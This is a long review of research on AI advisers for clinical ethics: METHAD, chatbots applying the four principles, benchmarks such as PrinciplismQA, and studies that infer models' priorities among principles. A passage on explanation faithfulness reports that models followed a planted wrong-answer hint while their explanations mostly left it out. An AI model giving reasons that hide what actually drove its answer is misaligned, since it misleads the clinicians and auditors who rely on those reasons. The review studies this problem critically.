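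Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, reject the idea that a machine could ever replace human ethical judgement, even in such an emergency, though they have worked on software that helps committees decide who may use genetic data. That software compares a researcher's request with the terms to which the data's donors agreed. It makes decisions more consistent, and it lets applicants see why a request failed and appeal. METHAD's task is different because a clinical ethics committee often has to work out what the terms should be, rather than apply terms that someone has already written down.

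They also worry that doctors and patients will rely on such a program too much, since people tend to stick to the first piece of evidence they receive, however weak. Experience with other medical software is mixed. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a trial in which a program listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted the dispatchers to likely cardiac arrests. The program recognised more cases than the dispatchers did, but its alerts did not significantly increase the number they identified. The dispatchers seem to have largely ignored it. Users could rely too much on an ethics adviser or ignore it, and nobody has yet tested how clinicians respond to METHAD.

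### The rival model of agents, deeds and consequences

*Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* (Coin and Dubljević, 2022) compares METHAD with the pair's own Agent-Deed-Consequence model. Their model scores the agent's character or intentions, the deed and its consequences, each from -2 to +2, with 0 for missing information. The overall judgement is positive if all three scores are positive and negative if all three are negative. They illustrate the model with a robot that searches a collapsed building and has to decide whether to amputate a trapped person's leg without consent.

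Critics give several reasons for thinking that METHAD is biased towards intervention. The output has no neutral midpoint, because 0.5 already counts as approval. The program considers outcomes twice, as benefits and as harms, but neglects fairness and other considerations that do not depend on outcomes. Many inputs are also subjective, so two users could receive different advice about the same patient.

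The point about the midpoint is correct but minor, because few outputs will be exactly 0.5 and the team could treat everything between 0.4 and 0.6 as undecided. Meier and colleagues say that a middling number marks a borderline case that needs closer scrutiny. Separating benefit from harm does not in itself favour treatment, since the harms count against it. But METHAD's outputs did lean towards treatment when competent patients refused it, and Meier traces this to the training cases. Coin and Dubljević were right about the direction of the error, but probably not about its main cause.

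Their own model avoids the hard part of the problem, because they would at first let a machine decide only when all three scores agree, which happens in 16 of the 125 possible combinations. This is a sensible precaution for a robot, but ethics committees rarely meet to discuss cases in which all the considerations agree. One of their example questions about agents is whether a particular person is "more worthy of saving", and few hospitals would want a program to score that.

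### Can it do better than a committee?

Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) argue in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* that a program of this kind must make decisions more accurate and more transparent than doctors and committees can by themselves. They doubt that METHAD can improve accuracy. A program that looks for lung cancer can outperform radiologists because its training data include tumours that the radiologists missed and later tests confirmed. METHAD learns only from committees' verdicts, or from predictions of them, and no later test reveals that a committee was wrong, so at best it can match the committees.

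Matching them would still be valuable in a hospital without a committee, or at night when nobody can convene one. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues accept this, and add that a program trained on the verdicts of many committees might even out the errors of each. But they also think the training cases were rather obvious. According to IEAI's *METHAD*, the project page of the Munich institute that funded the work, the team used situations in which people already share an understanding of what is permissible. Such cases suit a first test because the verdicts are less open to dispute, but they are also the cases in which doctors least need advice.

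Lessons from easy cases may not carry over to hard ones. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues mention Charlie Gard, a seriously ill British baby whose parents and doctors disagreed about further treatment. Easy cases can establish that short-term pain is worth bearing for a good chance of long-term survival, but not whether a child should undergo three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life. METHAD would return a number for this case too, but the number would not show how different the case was from those in its training set.

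Demaree-Cotton and colleagues are more hopeful about transparency. People often have strong moral intuitions without knowing where they come from. Even wrong advice from METHAD would help a committee explain its intuitions. If the program gave beneficence less weight than the committee did, the committee would have to say why it disagreed, and could then give the patient a better explanation.

### Visible weights and actual reasons

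This benefit depends on whether people can understand the map. Hildt argues that explanations are essential in moral matters, since users need to see whether the advice fits their own values. Hildt agrees that METHAD is highly interpretable in a technical sense, but finds the threshold of 0.5 arbitrary and the concepts poorly defined. In one of the published case analyses, the node for following the patient's best interest has a value of almost 1, autonomy about 0.2 and beneficence about 0.1. These numbers are hard to translate into the way a person would reason about the patient.

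Even the name of that node is ambiguous. A high value could mean that the treatment is in the patient's best interest, or that the decision should depend on best interests because the patient's wishes are unknown. The low value for beneficence is puzzling on the first reading and makes sense on the second, but then the node doesn't indicate whether to treat.

Part of the difficulty lies in the method itself. Nápoles (2024) criticises fuzzy cognitive maps in general because the meaning of the weights does not match the meaning of the nodes' values, and because the S-shaped function distorts the results arbitrarily. The charts that show METHAD's values changing from step to step are also easy to misread. Training of this kind rewards only the final value, so when support for treatment first rises and then falls, the early rise may only mean that information about benefit has a shorter path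 to the output than information about capacity. It need not mean that the program considered the medical benefit first and then took account of the patient's rights.

Byrnes and Robinson (2025) argue in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* that programs for ethics consultation would in effect be black boxes, and that staff who relied on them could not justify a decision to patients and colleagues. "Black box" is too strong a description of METHAD's mechanics, because anyone can inspect its 54 weights, but the point about justification is largely right. A nurse who tells a family that the link from capacity to autonomy has a weight of 0.8 has described a cause of the advice, not a reason for it. The nurse would still have to supply a reason, such as that the patient understood the risks and had refused the same treatment before.

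### The evidence on clinical use

In *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, a systematic review for *BMC Medical Ethics*, Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023) collected the arguments on both sides. They found 44 publications, 20 of them commentaries. Supporters hope the programs will provide advice in small hospitals and general practices that have no ethics service, and ease some of the burden on relatives who have to decide on a patient's behalf. Critics fear that the programs will reproduce existing biases, miss the context of a case and leave staff with less practice in ethical reasoning.

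Only one of the 44 publications in the review was based on empirical research. Together they discussed five programs, and only METHAD had been built. Much of the debate concerned the patient preference predictor, which would use data on similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would have wanted. The objection that a program might replace a patient's own wishes with statistics about their social group applies mainly to such predictors. METHAD takes the patient's wishes as an input, though it may give them too little weight.

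Benzinger and colleagues were surprised to find almost nothing on how clinicians and programs would work together. They also point out that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of human ethics consultation, so they have no standard for judging whether a program improves it, and more data would not solve this. A trial could still measure simpler things, such as how long a family waits for advice, or how often doctors change their minds after seeing METHAD's number and whether they can explain why.

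In their reply to the commentaries, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Ethics*, separate criticisms of how they built METHAD from the question of whether hospitals should use such programs. The distinction is useful because better data could address many of the criticisms of how it was built. More cases would help with refusals and mental health, and a count of the labels would provide the missing baseline, but no amount of data would address the objection that patients are owed reasons from someone who can answer for them.

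By 2026 Meier had become quite cautious, holding that real ethical decisions are "best left to humans for the time being" but that both METHAD and chatbots may already be useful for teaching. Meier's ideal tool would give a definite verdict as a number and justify it in words, whereas METHAD provides only the number.

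## Chatbots that answer clinical ethics questions by the four principles

A doctor can describe a patient to a chatbot in ordinary language and get a reply in prose, whereas METHAD needs up to twenty answers about the patient and returns a single number. The large language model behind the chatbot was trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next words, so nobody has to code duty values or collect experts' verdicts on similar patients. Its answers often mention the four principles unprompted, because the principles dominate writing on medical ethics, and users can also instruct it to use them.

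An answer about a patient's refusal of treatment still depends on how autonomous the refusal is and how much that autonomy should count against the lost benefit. Earlier programs recorded these two judgements as numbers. A chatbot's reply combines them in a paragraph of prose, so the user can't see each one separately.

### A woman in labour refuses a caesarean

In March 2023, Rahimzadeh, one of METHAD's critics, and several colleagues wanted to know whether medical students still needed ethics teaching now that ChatGPT existed. They asked the newly released GPT-4 for an ethics work-up on a woman who refuses a caesarean she needs. They gave no other details and mentioned no principles. GPT-4 added that the woman is 36 weeks pregnant and in active labour, that a complication endangers her and the baby, and that she insists on a vaginal delivery. It then wrote a paragraph on each of the four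 principles and a conclusion that did not choose a course of action.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues thought the answer was roughly what a student should produce. Meier agreed that it handled beneficence and justice well, but found grave mistakes on non-maleficence and autonomy.

In one mistake, GPT-4 confused what the woman wanted with what the doctors advised. It wrote that, where only a caesarean would prevent harm, a vaginal delivery "against the woman's wishes" would be unethical, even though she wanted a vaginal delivery. The sentence sounds like medical ethics but makes no sense, and GPT-4 repeated it in the conclusion.

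GPT-4's other, more serious mistake was that it did not distinguish between overriding the woman's refusal for her own sake and overriding it for the baby's. If the complication threatened only her, she would be like a Jehovah's Witness who declines a blood transfusion, and her refusal would settle the matter. When the baby is also at risk, the decision affects someone who cannot decide, and Meier holds that non-maleficence may then outweigh autonomy. People disagree about whether it ever should, but the two cases clearly need different arguments. GPT-4 wrote that respecting the refusal would be ethical if the obstetrician judged a vaginal delivery safe for both, which would let the woman refuse only what her doctor thought she could safely do without.

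Later in the conversation, the researchers asked how a doctor should tell the woman about the decision to operate against her wishes. GPT-4 had first affirmed her right to refuse, but it now suggested that the doctor explain that the baby's safety had to come first and offer her emotional support. It did not challenge the assumption in the question that the doctors would operate.

METHAD's worst errors also concerned competent patients who refused treatment. Its designers could trace these errors to a shortage of training cases and add more cases, whereas a doctor who spots such an error in a chatbot's answer can only point it out or rephrase the question. Meier warns against assuming that later models share the faults of earlier ones, so the test is best read as a record of how the tested models performed at the time.

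### Chatbots and METHAD compared

Meier's 2026 article compares the two kinds of adviser without giving either an overall score, because their inputs and outputs are too different:

| | METHAD | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| **Input** | Up to twenty numerical values | A description in words |
| **Output** | A number from 0 to 1 | Text |
| **Justification** | None in words | Arguments, which may not be why the model gave its answer |
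| **Inspection** | People can read every node and link | The model's internal workings are very hard to interpret |
| **Verdict** | Always definite | Often a list of considerations on both sides |

METHAD's form is tedious to fill in, but it also works as a checklist, with questions about matters such as advance directives. A chatbot will answer without this information, and GPT-4 even invented the patient. Meier is especially worried about invented facts that look convincing.

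Meier attributes the lack of definite verdicts to guardrails, restrictions companies place on their chatbots to avoid harmful answers. The trade article *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* gives a small example. The bioethicist Craig Klugman asked Google's Gemini whether it could conduct an ethics consultation, and it replied that it could not provide one in a hospital.

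This reluctance is easy to overcome. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, told five models to answer 60 medical dilemmas with yes or no, three times each. They got a valid verdict in 897 of 900 attempts; one model refused all three times on a single case. A doctor can therefore usually get a definite recommendation by asking for one, along with a confidence rating and a reason. This comes close to Meier's ideal of a number with a verbal justification, but nobody has shown that either is reliable.

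### How PrinciplismQA tests a model

*PrinciplismQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 3,648 questions built around the four principles. The 2,182 multiple-choice questions, called Knowledge, test whether a model understands the principles. The 1,466 open-ended questions, called Practice, test whether it can apply them to a clinical dilemma with more than one defensible solution. Fifty-eight per cent of the Practice questions involve several principles, compared with 13 per cent of the Knowledge questions.

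The Knowledge questions come from 350 textbooks. Language models selected passages and turned them into questions, and two experts reviewed each of about 2,500 drafts, revising 393 and deleting 318. One published example is about how to make decisions for a patient with diminished autonomy. The right answer is to ensure that a suitable surrogate, acting without coercion, decides for the patient. The wrong answers are to leave out the family, to disregard the patient's present circumstances, and to put the medical team's opinions above the surrogate's. Someone who has never studied ethics could probably rule these out.

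The Practice questions come from the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, which publishes clinical dilemmas with expert commentaries. Language models extracted the key points from each commentary, and at least two reviewers checked them. Each question has three to eight key points. The reviewers for both parts were four practising physicians and eight medical postgraduates, so the specialist knowledge of ethics comes mainly from the textbooks and commentaries.

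Another language model scores each answer. It gives 1 point for each key point the answer fully covers, 0.5 for each it partially covers and 0 for each it omits, then divides the total by the number of key points. An answer that covers two of four key points fully and one partially scores 2.5 / 4 = 62.5 per cent. In one published case, a doctor could defend either discharging or restraining the patient. An answer earns points for identifying the conflict between autonomy and the duties to help and not to harm, comparing the two options, and agreeing with the experts' view.

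MedEthEx and METHAD had to match a verdict, but here most of the score can depend on which considerations an answer mentions. A balanced list of the kind Meier finds unhelpful may therefore score well. The scoring also does not deduct marks for irrelevant or mistaken points, which favours long answers. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may give high scores for fluency rather than good reasoning. *MedConstBench* (2026) instead uses a panel of judge models and scores every answer on the same twelve criteria, three for each principle.

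To check the judge, three experts independently graded 480 answers. Their agreement with each other was 0.67, where 1 is perfect, and the judge's agreement with their average was 0.71. Hong and colleagues conclude that the judge is slightly more consistent than humans, but an average is easier to agree with than an individual because some of the individuals' errors cancel out. A fourth expert as reliable as the other three would reach about 0.75 against their average, so the judge is nearly as consistent as an expert and still good enough for comparing models.

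### Knowing a principle and applying it

Hong and colleagues tested 24 models or versions of models, eight of them trained specifically for medicine. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Overall | Knowledge | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.7 | 74.7 | 70.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 71.6 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.3 | 70.2 | 72.4 |
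| Claude Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning | 68.7 | 70.0 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.3 | 68.0 | 66.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B (medical) | 65.9 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 64.3 | 64.4 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.5 | 58.4 | 48.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 52.8 | 65.5 | 40.1 |

Twenty of the 24 models scored higher on Knowledge than on Practice, but three of the four best did better on Practice. The comparison doesn't support Hong and colleagues' conclusion that models know ethics but struggle to apply it, because the two scores measure different things. A model that guesses gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, while an empty answer to an open question gets nothing. The paper reports no results from human doctors, so it is unclear whether 70 per cent on one part is better than 70 per cent on the other.

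Comparing models on the same part gives better evidence of a gap between knowledge and practice. o3 leads Gemma3-27B by 9 points on Knowledge and by 41 on Practice. MedGemma-27B is Gemma3-27B with additional medical training, which raised its Practice score by 24 points and lowered its Knowledge score by 1. Two models can therefore have similar Knowledge scores and still differ greatly in how many of the experts' considerations their answers include. Extended reasoning before answering added only 2.9 points to the Practice score of Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.9 to that of Claude Sonnet 4.

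The results for individual principles should be read with care. Hong and colleagues write that models struggle most with beneficence, especially in Practice, but their figures show the weakness in Knowledge. o3 scored 67 per cent on Knowledge questions about beneficence, its lowest result for any principle, but 82 per cent on the corresponding Practice questions, its highest. Gemma3-27B scored only 15 per cent on the Knowledge questions about beneficence, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Such a low score suggests a problem with the questions, perhaps misleading options, rather than ignorance of the principle.

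The way Hong and colleagues selected questions may have contributed. To make the test harder, they removed questions that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly. Yet every model tested, including those two, answered 558 of the remaining Knowledge questions correctly. The paper does not explain why. The models may have changed their answers between runs, or the experts may have rewritten questions after the filtering.

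Some models may also have been trained on the cases. The journal's dilemmas and commentaries are online, and the companies behind several models don't disclose their training data. MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers altered well-known ethics cases. The models sometimes missed the change and usually defaulted to the familiar answer. Practice would be a stronger test if it included versions of its cases altered so that the published commentaries no longer applied.

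### Tests published in 2026

Published tests lag well behind the newest models. The audit by Mitsuyama and colleagues appeared in October 2026 but covers GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B, all released in 2025 or earlier. Its results therefore give a rather dated picture of what the best chatbots can do.

The audit measures only agreement and sets no correct answers. Pairs of models gave the same verdict in 79 per cent of comparisons. Much of the disagreement came from Llama-3-8B, which approved the proposed action in 17 per cent of its answers, while the other four approved it in 39 to 44 per cent. Those four were unanimous in 45 of 59 cases, so in about one case in four the advice depended on which of them the doctor used. The advice could also vary between identical attempts, as DeepSeek-R1's did in 9 of 60 cases. The typical scenario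 was only 18 words long, so fuller descriptions might raise or lower these figures.

Language models have also made it much easier to include justice, which the earlier medical advisers left out. A chatbot can discuss it without any new scale or training cases. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models a choice between two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has damaged their health by heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or a poor diet. People and models held that patient about equally responsible for the behaviour, with average ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. Most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models generally preferred to choose at random. Extended reasoning, if anything, strengthened the models' preference.

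The models may well have been right, because there are good reasons not to make medical care a reward for healthy living. But a hospital would be wrong to assume that a chatbot's advice reflects what the public thinks. The framing of a question can also affect the advice. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), models gave more weight to justice when a committee was making the decision than when an individual or a clinical team was.

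### Whether the justification explains the answer

A chatbot may recommend accepting a refusal and write that autonomy outweighs beneficence. That is a reason for the recommendation, but it may not be what produced it. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) argues that language models often construct such explanations after the decision, and that people who mistake them for the cause will trust the models too much. MedEthEx doesn't have this problem, because when it accepts a refusal on the ground that the autonomy differential is at least 3, that clause produced the advice. METHAD's weights also produce its advice but are poor reasons for it, whereas a chatbot may give a good reason that played no part in producing its advice.

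Researchers can test whether a chatbot's explanation reveals what influenced its answer by changing the question and seeing how the answer changes. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions, with a hint that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option in 74 to 85 per cent of cases. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. This is strong evidence that explanations can leave out what influenced an answer, because the researchers knew the hint had changed the answers. A doctor who asks a chatbot to confirm that a patient's refusal of treatment should stand may be giving it a similar hint.

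In a second experiment, which is harder to interpret, the models listed up to five steps of reasoning, each with a quotation from the question. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the quotations one at a time and asked again, and the answer changed only about 10 per cent of the time. They take this as likely evidence that the models often added the steps after reaching an answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six mostly smaller models. Removing a medical concept that the model had cited changed the answer 23 per cent of the time.

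But a reason can contribute to a verdict that would be the same without it. Suppose a competent patient refuses a dangerous operation that would bring little benefit. Autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence all support accepting the refusal, so removing any one of them would leave the verdict unchanged, even if all three had contributed to it. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing single steps misses such combinations. This may also explain why Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited concept changed correct answers less often than wrong ones, a result they call a paradox. An easy question usually contains several clues to the right answer, so losing one makes little difference.

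Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed on 81 per cent of answers but shared only 9 per cent of the concepts they cited. The overlap was similarly low, between 3 and 14 per cent, when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, so the measure probably counts differences in wording as differences in reasoning.

Both studies used exam questions with one right answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models' justifications and choices on moral dilemmas, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. In 86 per cent of responses, the justification was at one of the two highest stages, which appeal to abstract principles. Most models' choices fitted their justifications reasonably well, but some models gave high-minded arguments for choices more typical of following rules or social expectations. Mitsuyama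 and colleagues compared the reasons given on seven dilemmas where all five models had answered no, and found that the main reasons differed materially on two. Comparisons like these can reveal inconsistencies, but even a perfect fit between a justification and a choice doesn't show that the justification caused the choice.

PrinciplismQA cannot detect the difference either. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a checklist verifies what an answer states, not why the model produced it. To find out whether autonomy affects a verdict, researchers have to change the patient's autonomy and hold everything else constant. MedEthEx's eighteen kinds of refusal would suit this well. Researchers could keep the infection and the antibiotic the same and change the patient's motive from an irrational fear to a settled religious belief. If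 a model's answers cited autonomy as decisive but gave both patients the same advice, its explanation would be doubtful.

Whether a model's explanation gives the real cause of its answer matters more for some uses than for others. A doctor can assess a chatbot's argument on its merits, whatever produced it, and a good argument may reveal something the doctor had missed. When a program acts by itself, people also need to know why it acted so they can predict how it will treat the next patient, and an explanation that leaves out the real cause is useless for that.

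### Safeguards for agents that act

In *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026) consider language-model programs that make clinical decisions with little or no human supervision. They mention a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in 2025 that would make AI systems eligible to prescribe drugs.

Bisson and colleagues give the fictional example of a 67-year-old with metastatic pancreatic cancer who wants aggressive treatment whatever the prognosis, after two lines of treatment have failed. In one version, the agent recommends palliative care, which they describe as giving autonomy too little priority. In the other, it gives a third line of treatment, and the patient dies after severe side effects. The conflict is less even than the example suggests, because a request for treatment does not bind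 a doctor as a refusal does. A doctor could decline to give a toxic drug with almost no prospect of benefit and still respect the patient.

Bisson and colleagues propose six safeguards:

- An ethical reasoning module reviews the agent's decisions, discusses them with the agent and keeps a record of the trade-offs for auditors. Regulators would have to approve the module.
- Humans can question or reject any decision, and the system must call one in when a decision passes a set threshold, such as a high-risk procedure or an irreversible outcome. The system records who intervened.
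- A profile of each patient's preferences draws on advance directives and surveys of values, and the agent updates it as circumstances change.
- Hospital ethics committees get training and tools for reviewing agents' decisions.
- An international consortium maintains an open collection of ethical scenarios for testing agents before and after their release.
- Regulators allow trials in real clinics for a limited time and under close monitoring.

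Bisson and colleagues make these proposals in a short article and report no test of them. Several of the team have financial ties to drug, diagnostics or AI companies, though most of the proposals would add to the obligations of companies that sell such agents.

The reasoning module is the least convincing safeguard by itself. Its records would contain the reasons the agent stated, but Afolabi and colleagues' hint experiment shows that stated reasons can omit what changed an answer. If the module used a similar language model, it might also make the same mistakes as the agent and so approve them. Auditors would learn more by changing one fact in a recorded case and rerunning the agent.

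The scenario collection would have the same limits as PrinciplismQA, which Hong and colleagues intend for programs that point out ethical considerations to clinicians, not for programs that decide alone. Supervised trials could provide evidence of what happens to patients, which none of the written tests can.

Human intervention is the most useful of the six because it can be triggered by what the agent is about to do, regardless of the reasons the agent gives. But the thresholds for intervention have to cover decisions not to act. If a hospital set them only for dangerous procedures, a doctor would check a decision to give third-line cancer treatment but not a decision to withhold it. The Andersons' reminder robot had a similar weakness, because nobody learned when it decided not to notify the overseer.

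## Measuring which principles language models put first

Pontier and Hoorn chose a weight for each principle, and their program used the weights to calculate which action to recommend. With a language model, researchers have to work backward, giving it many dilemmas, recording its choices, and estimating the priorities that would best explain them. A hospital might want such an estimate before letting patients consult a chatbot, to find out whether it tends to side with those who refuse treatment.

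Asking the model for its priorities would be quicker but less reliable. The students in Page's study, for example, did not follow their stated weights when they judged particular cases. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines the same discrepancy in language models by comparing the values they rank highest in the abstract with those they favor when choosing between actions.

### From choices to weights

To infer priorities from a choice, researchers need to know which principles favour which option. Mitsuyama and colleagues labelled their dilemmas with the principles involved but not with the side each principle was on, so their data can't be used in this way. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, label both options in every case. An option gets +1 for a principle it promotes, -1 for one it violates and 0 for one it doesn't affect. Subtracting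 the second option's labels from the first's gives a difference between -2 and 2 for each principle, much like the duty differentials in MedEthEx. They then look for the weights that best fit this equation:

log-odds of choosing the first option = sum over principles of (weight × difference)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing the first option to the chance of choosing the second. They are 0 when the model chooses both options equally often.

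Take two invented dilemmas that involve only beneficence and autonomy, each put to a model ten times:

| Dilemma | Beneficence difference | Autonomy difference | First option chosen | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -1 | 2 | 9 of 10 | 2.20 |
| 2 | -2 | 1 | 5 of 10 | 0 |

In the second dilemma the two principles cancel out, so autonomy must have twice the weight of beneficence. If b is the weight of beneficence, the first dilemma gives 2 × 2b - b = 2.20. Beneficence therefore has a weight of 0.73 and autonomy a weight of 1.46. With fifty dilemmas and four principles, no set of weights fits exactly, so logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the best approximation.

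Chandak and colleagues also convert the weights into percentages that add up to 100:

priority of a principle = e^(weight / 0.262) / sum of the same expression over all principles

The constant 0.262 was chosen because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. In the example, this constant gives autonomy 94 per cent and beneficence 6 per cent, although autonomy's weight is only twice beneficence's. A simpler method is to count wins, which gives autonomy 70 per cent because it won 14 of the 20 choices. *Mind the Gap* describes a third method, which treats each choice as a match between the values behind the two actions and calculates Elo ratings, as in chess. Because studies use different methods, their percentages are not comparable, even when they describe the same behaviour.

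### Fifty dilemmas for models and physicians

Chandak and colleagues' instrument, VALUEPRISM, has 50 clinical dilemmas in which both options are medically reasonable. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and non-maleficence but violates autonomy and justice. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed, often because the decision depended on clinical evidence or because the patient's capacity already settled it. Twelve models available in January 2026 answered each case ten times in free text, and 25 American physicians answered each case once.

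The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70 per cent of their votes. The models, by contrast, rarely changed their minds: a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 per cent of cases, and it was no more hesitant about the cases that divided the physicians. These are some of the inferred priorities, in per cent:

| | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Justice |
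|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 14.8 | 28.6 | 43.7 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.2 | 35.5 | 31.2 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11.1 | 15.8 | 28.6 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.6 | 21.8 | 20.5 | 5.1 |
| Grok 4 | 8.5 | 43.1 | 8.1 | 40.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.1 | 67.6 | 6.1 | 14.2 |

Chandak and colleagues conclude that most models fall within the range of the physicians. Eight of the twelve models were within the distance from the pooled physician profile that covers 95 per cent of individual physicians. This test is lenient because some of the spread among physicians is noise, which widens the range that a model has to fall into. Each physician's profile rests on only 50 single answers, and 14 of the 25 profiles could not be told apart from equal weights. A second statistical analysis, which allows for this noise, casts doubt on four of the eight models.

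The test also combines all four principles into one distance, so its result doesn't show a consistent difference on autonomy. Seventeen of the 25 physicians gave autonomy more weight than any of the twelve models did, and six models gave it less weight than any physician. On this evidence, a patient who wants to refuse care would usually find more support from a doctor on the panel than from a chatbot.

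The exact profiles are less reliable than this comparison. When eight physicians labelled the cases again without seeing the original labels, pairs of them agreed on only 59 per cent of the labels. They mostly disagreed about whether a principle was involved. With the new labels, only six of the twelve models kept the same top principle, and two kept the same order of all four. The ranking of models by distance from the physicians changed much less. The profiles also go out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July 2026, gave autonomy about twice the weight that GPT-5.2 had and justice less than half, and its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases.

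### Rare diseases and the preference for justice

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, by a partly overlapping team, reported a much more uniform result. The study gave 11 models 208 short cases based on data about real rare diseases. In one, a 35-year-old woman with worsening stiffness and frequent falls asks for an experimental gene therapy that has helped some patients and irreversibly harmed nearly as many others. Each option counts for a single principle; in this case, giving the therapy counts for autonomy and advising against it counts for non-maleficence. The models had to reply with one letter and no explanation.

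A principle's win rate is the number of times a model chose it divided by the number of cases that offered it. Justice had the highest win rate in all 11 models, ranging from 57 per cent for Qwen3-14B to 70 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. Autonomy consistently ranked above beneficence, but the order of beneficence and non-maleficence varied between models.

The team divided justice into four kinds: helping those in greatest need, correcting unequal access, sharing resources equally, and doing the most good overall. When the models chose justice, it was mostly the equal-sharing kind. The team worries that models will neglect the severity of a patient's illness. But the team's definition of equality covers whether a very expensive therapy is justifiable when it uses a disproportionate share of the budget. A model that refuses to fund a drug costing two million dollars a year would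 count as favouring equal sharing, though it might be refusing only because of the cost.

The study's finding that models favour justice when a committee decides is weaker than it looks, because nearly all the cases that offered justice had a committee deciding. In the analysis of the GPT models, 324 of the 357 answers to cases offering justice came from committee cases and only 6 from cases where an individual decided. Even a model that chose at random would therefore pick justice mainly when a committee was deciding. The odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times as high with an individual in charge as with a committee, but this may be because the committee cases usually offered justice, which the models preferred anyway. To separate the effect of who decides from the effect of which principles are offered, the team would have to change only the decision-maker and keep the rest of the case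 the same.

Justice came first for only three of the 12 models in VALUEPRISM, but for all 11 in the rare-disease study. Different model versions are unlikely to explain so large a gap, since both studies tested models from most of the same companies, and DeepSeek's scored high on justice in both. The difference in dilemmas is a more likely cause. The rare-disease dilemmas include decisions by committees that allocate trial places and costly drugs and are supposed to consider fairness, whereas VALUEPRISM includes many bedside decisions about one patient. The scoring methods may also contribute, because an option counts toward every principle it promotes in VALUEPRISM but toward only one in the rare-disease study.

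### Changing the words and the order

An inferred priority is of little use if trivial changes to the question would reverse it. Chandak and colleagues tested the effect of wording by having a model paraphrase the morally relevant phrases in each case. Three models changed their recommendations in fewer than 9 per cent of trials, compared with 3 per cent when they saw the original text again. When the phrases were turned into their opposites, for example so that the patient now wanted the other treatment, the models changed their recommendations in 23 per cent of trials. They therefore responded more to content than to style. However, more than three quarters of the recommendations stayed the same after the reversal, which is reasonable only where another principle was strong enough to decide the case.

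A bigger problem is that a model's ranking can depend on the order in which the options are presented. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven principles from general moral psychology. The answers give a ranking only if they contain no circles, such as A being worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. MedEthEx's four verdicts violate this condition. The researchers used six sets of violations, ranging from more to less severe, and presented the options in both orders. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, swapping the options changed the ranking or whether there was one. In one set, Grok's top principle fell to sixth of seven after the swap.

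When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers, four of the five models had a clear ranking of the principles, and the four rankings were nearly the same. But pooling hid how the individual sets of answers differed from these rankings. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the individual sets.

Some of these reversals may have nothing to do with values. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas, with the two options in both orders, and asked for a single letter. Claude Opus 4.8 mostly gave the same letter regardless of order on 11 dilemmas, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on all 18. A model that always answers "B" chooses each side half the time once the researchers swap the options, so it looks perfectly balanced. When the models were allowed to reason first, the share of dilemmas on which they stuck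 to one letter fell to 22 per cent for both Claude and DeepSeek.

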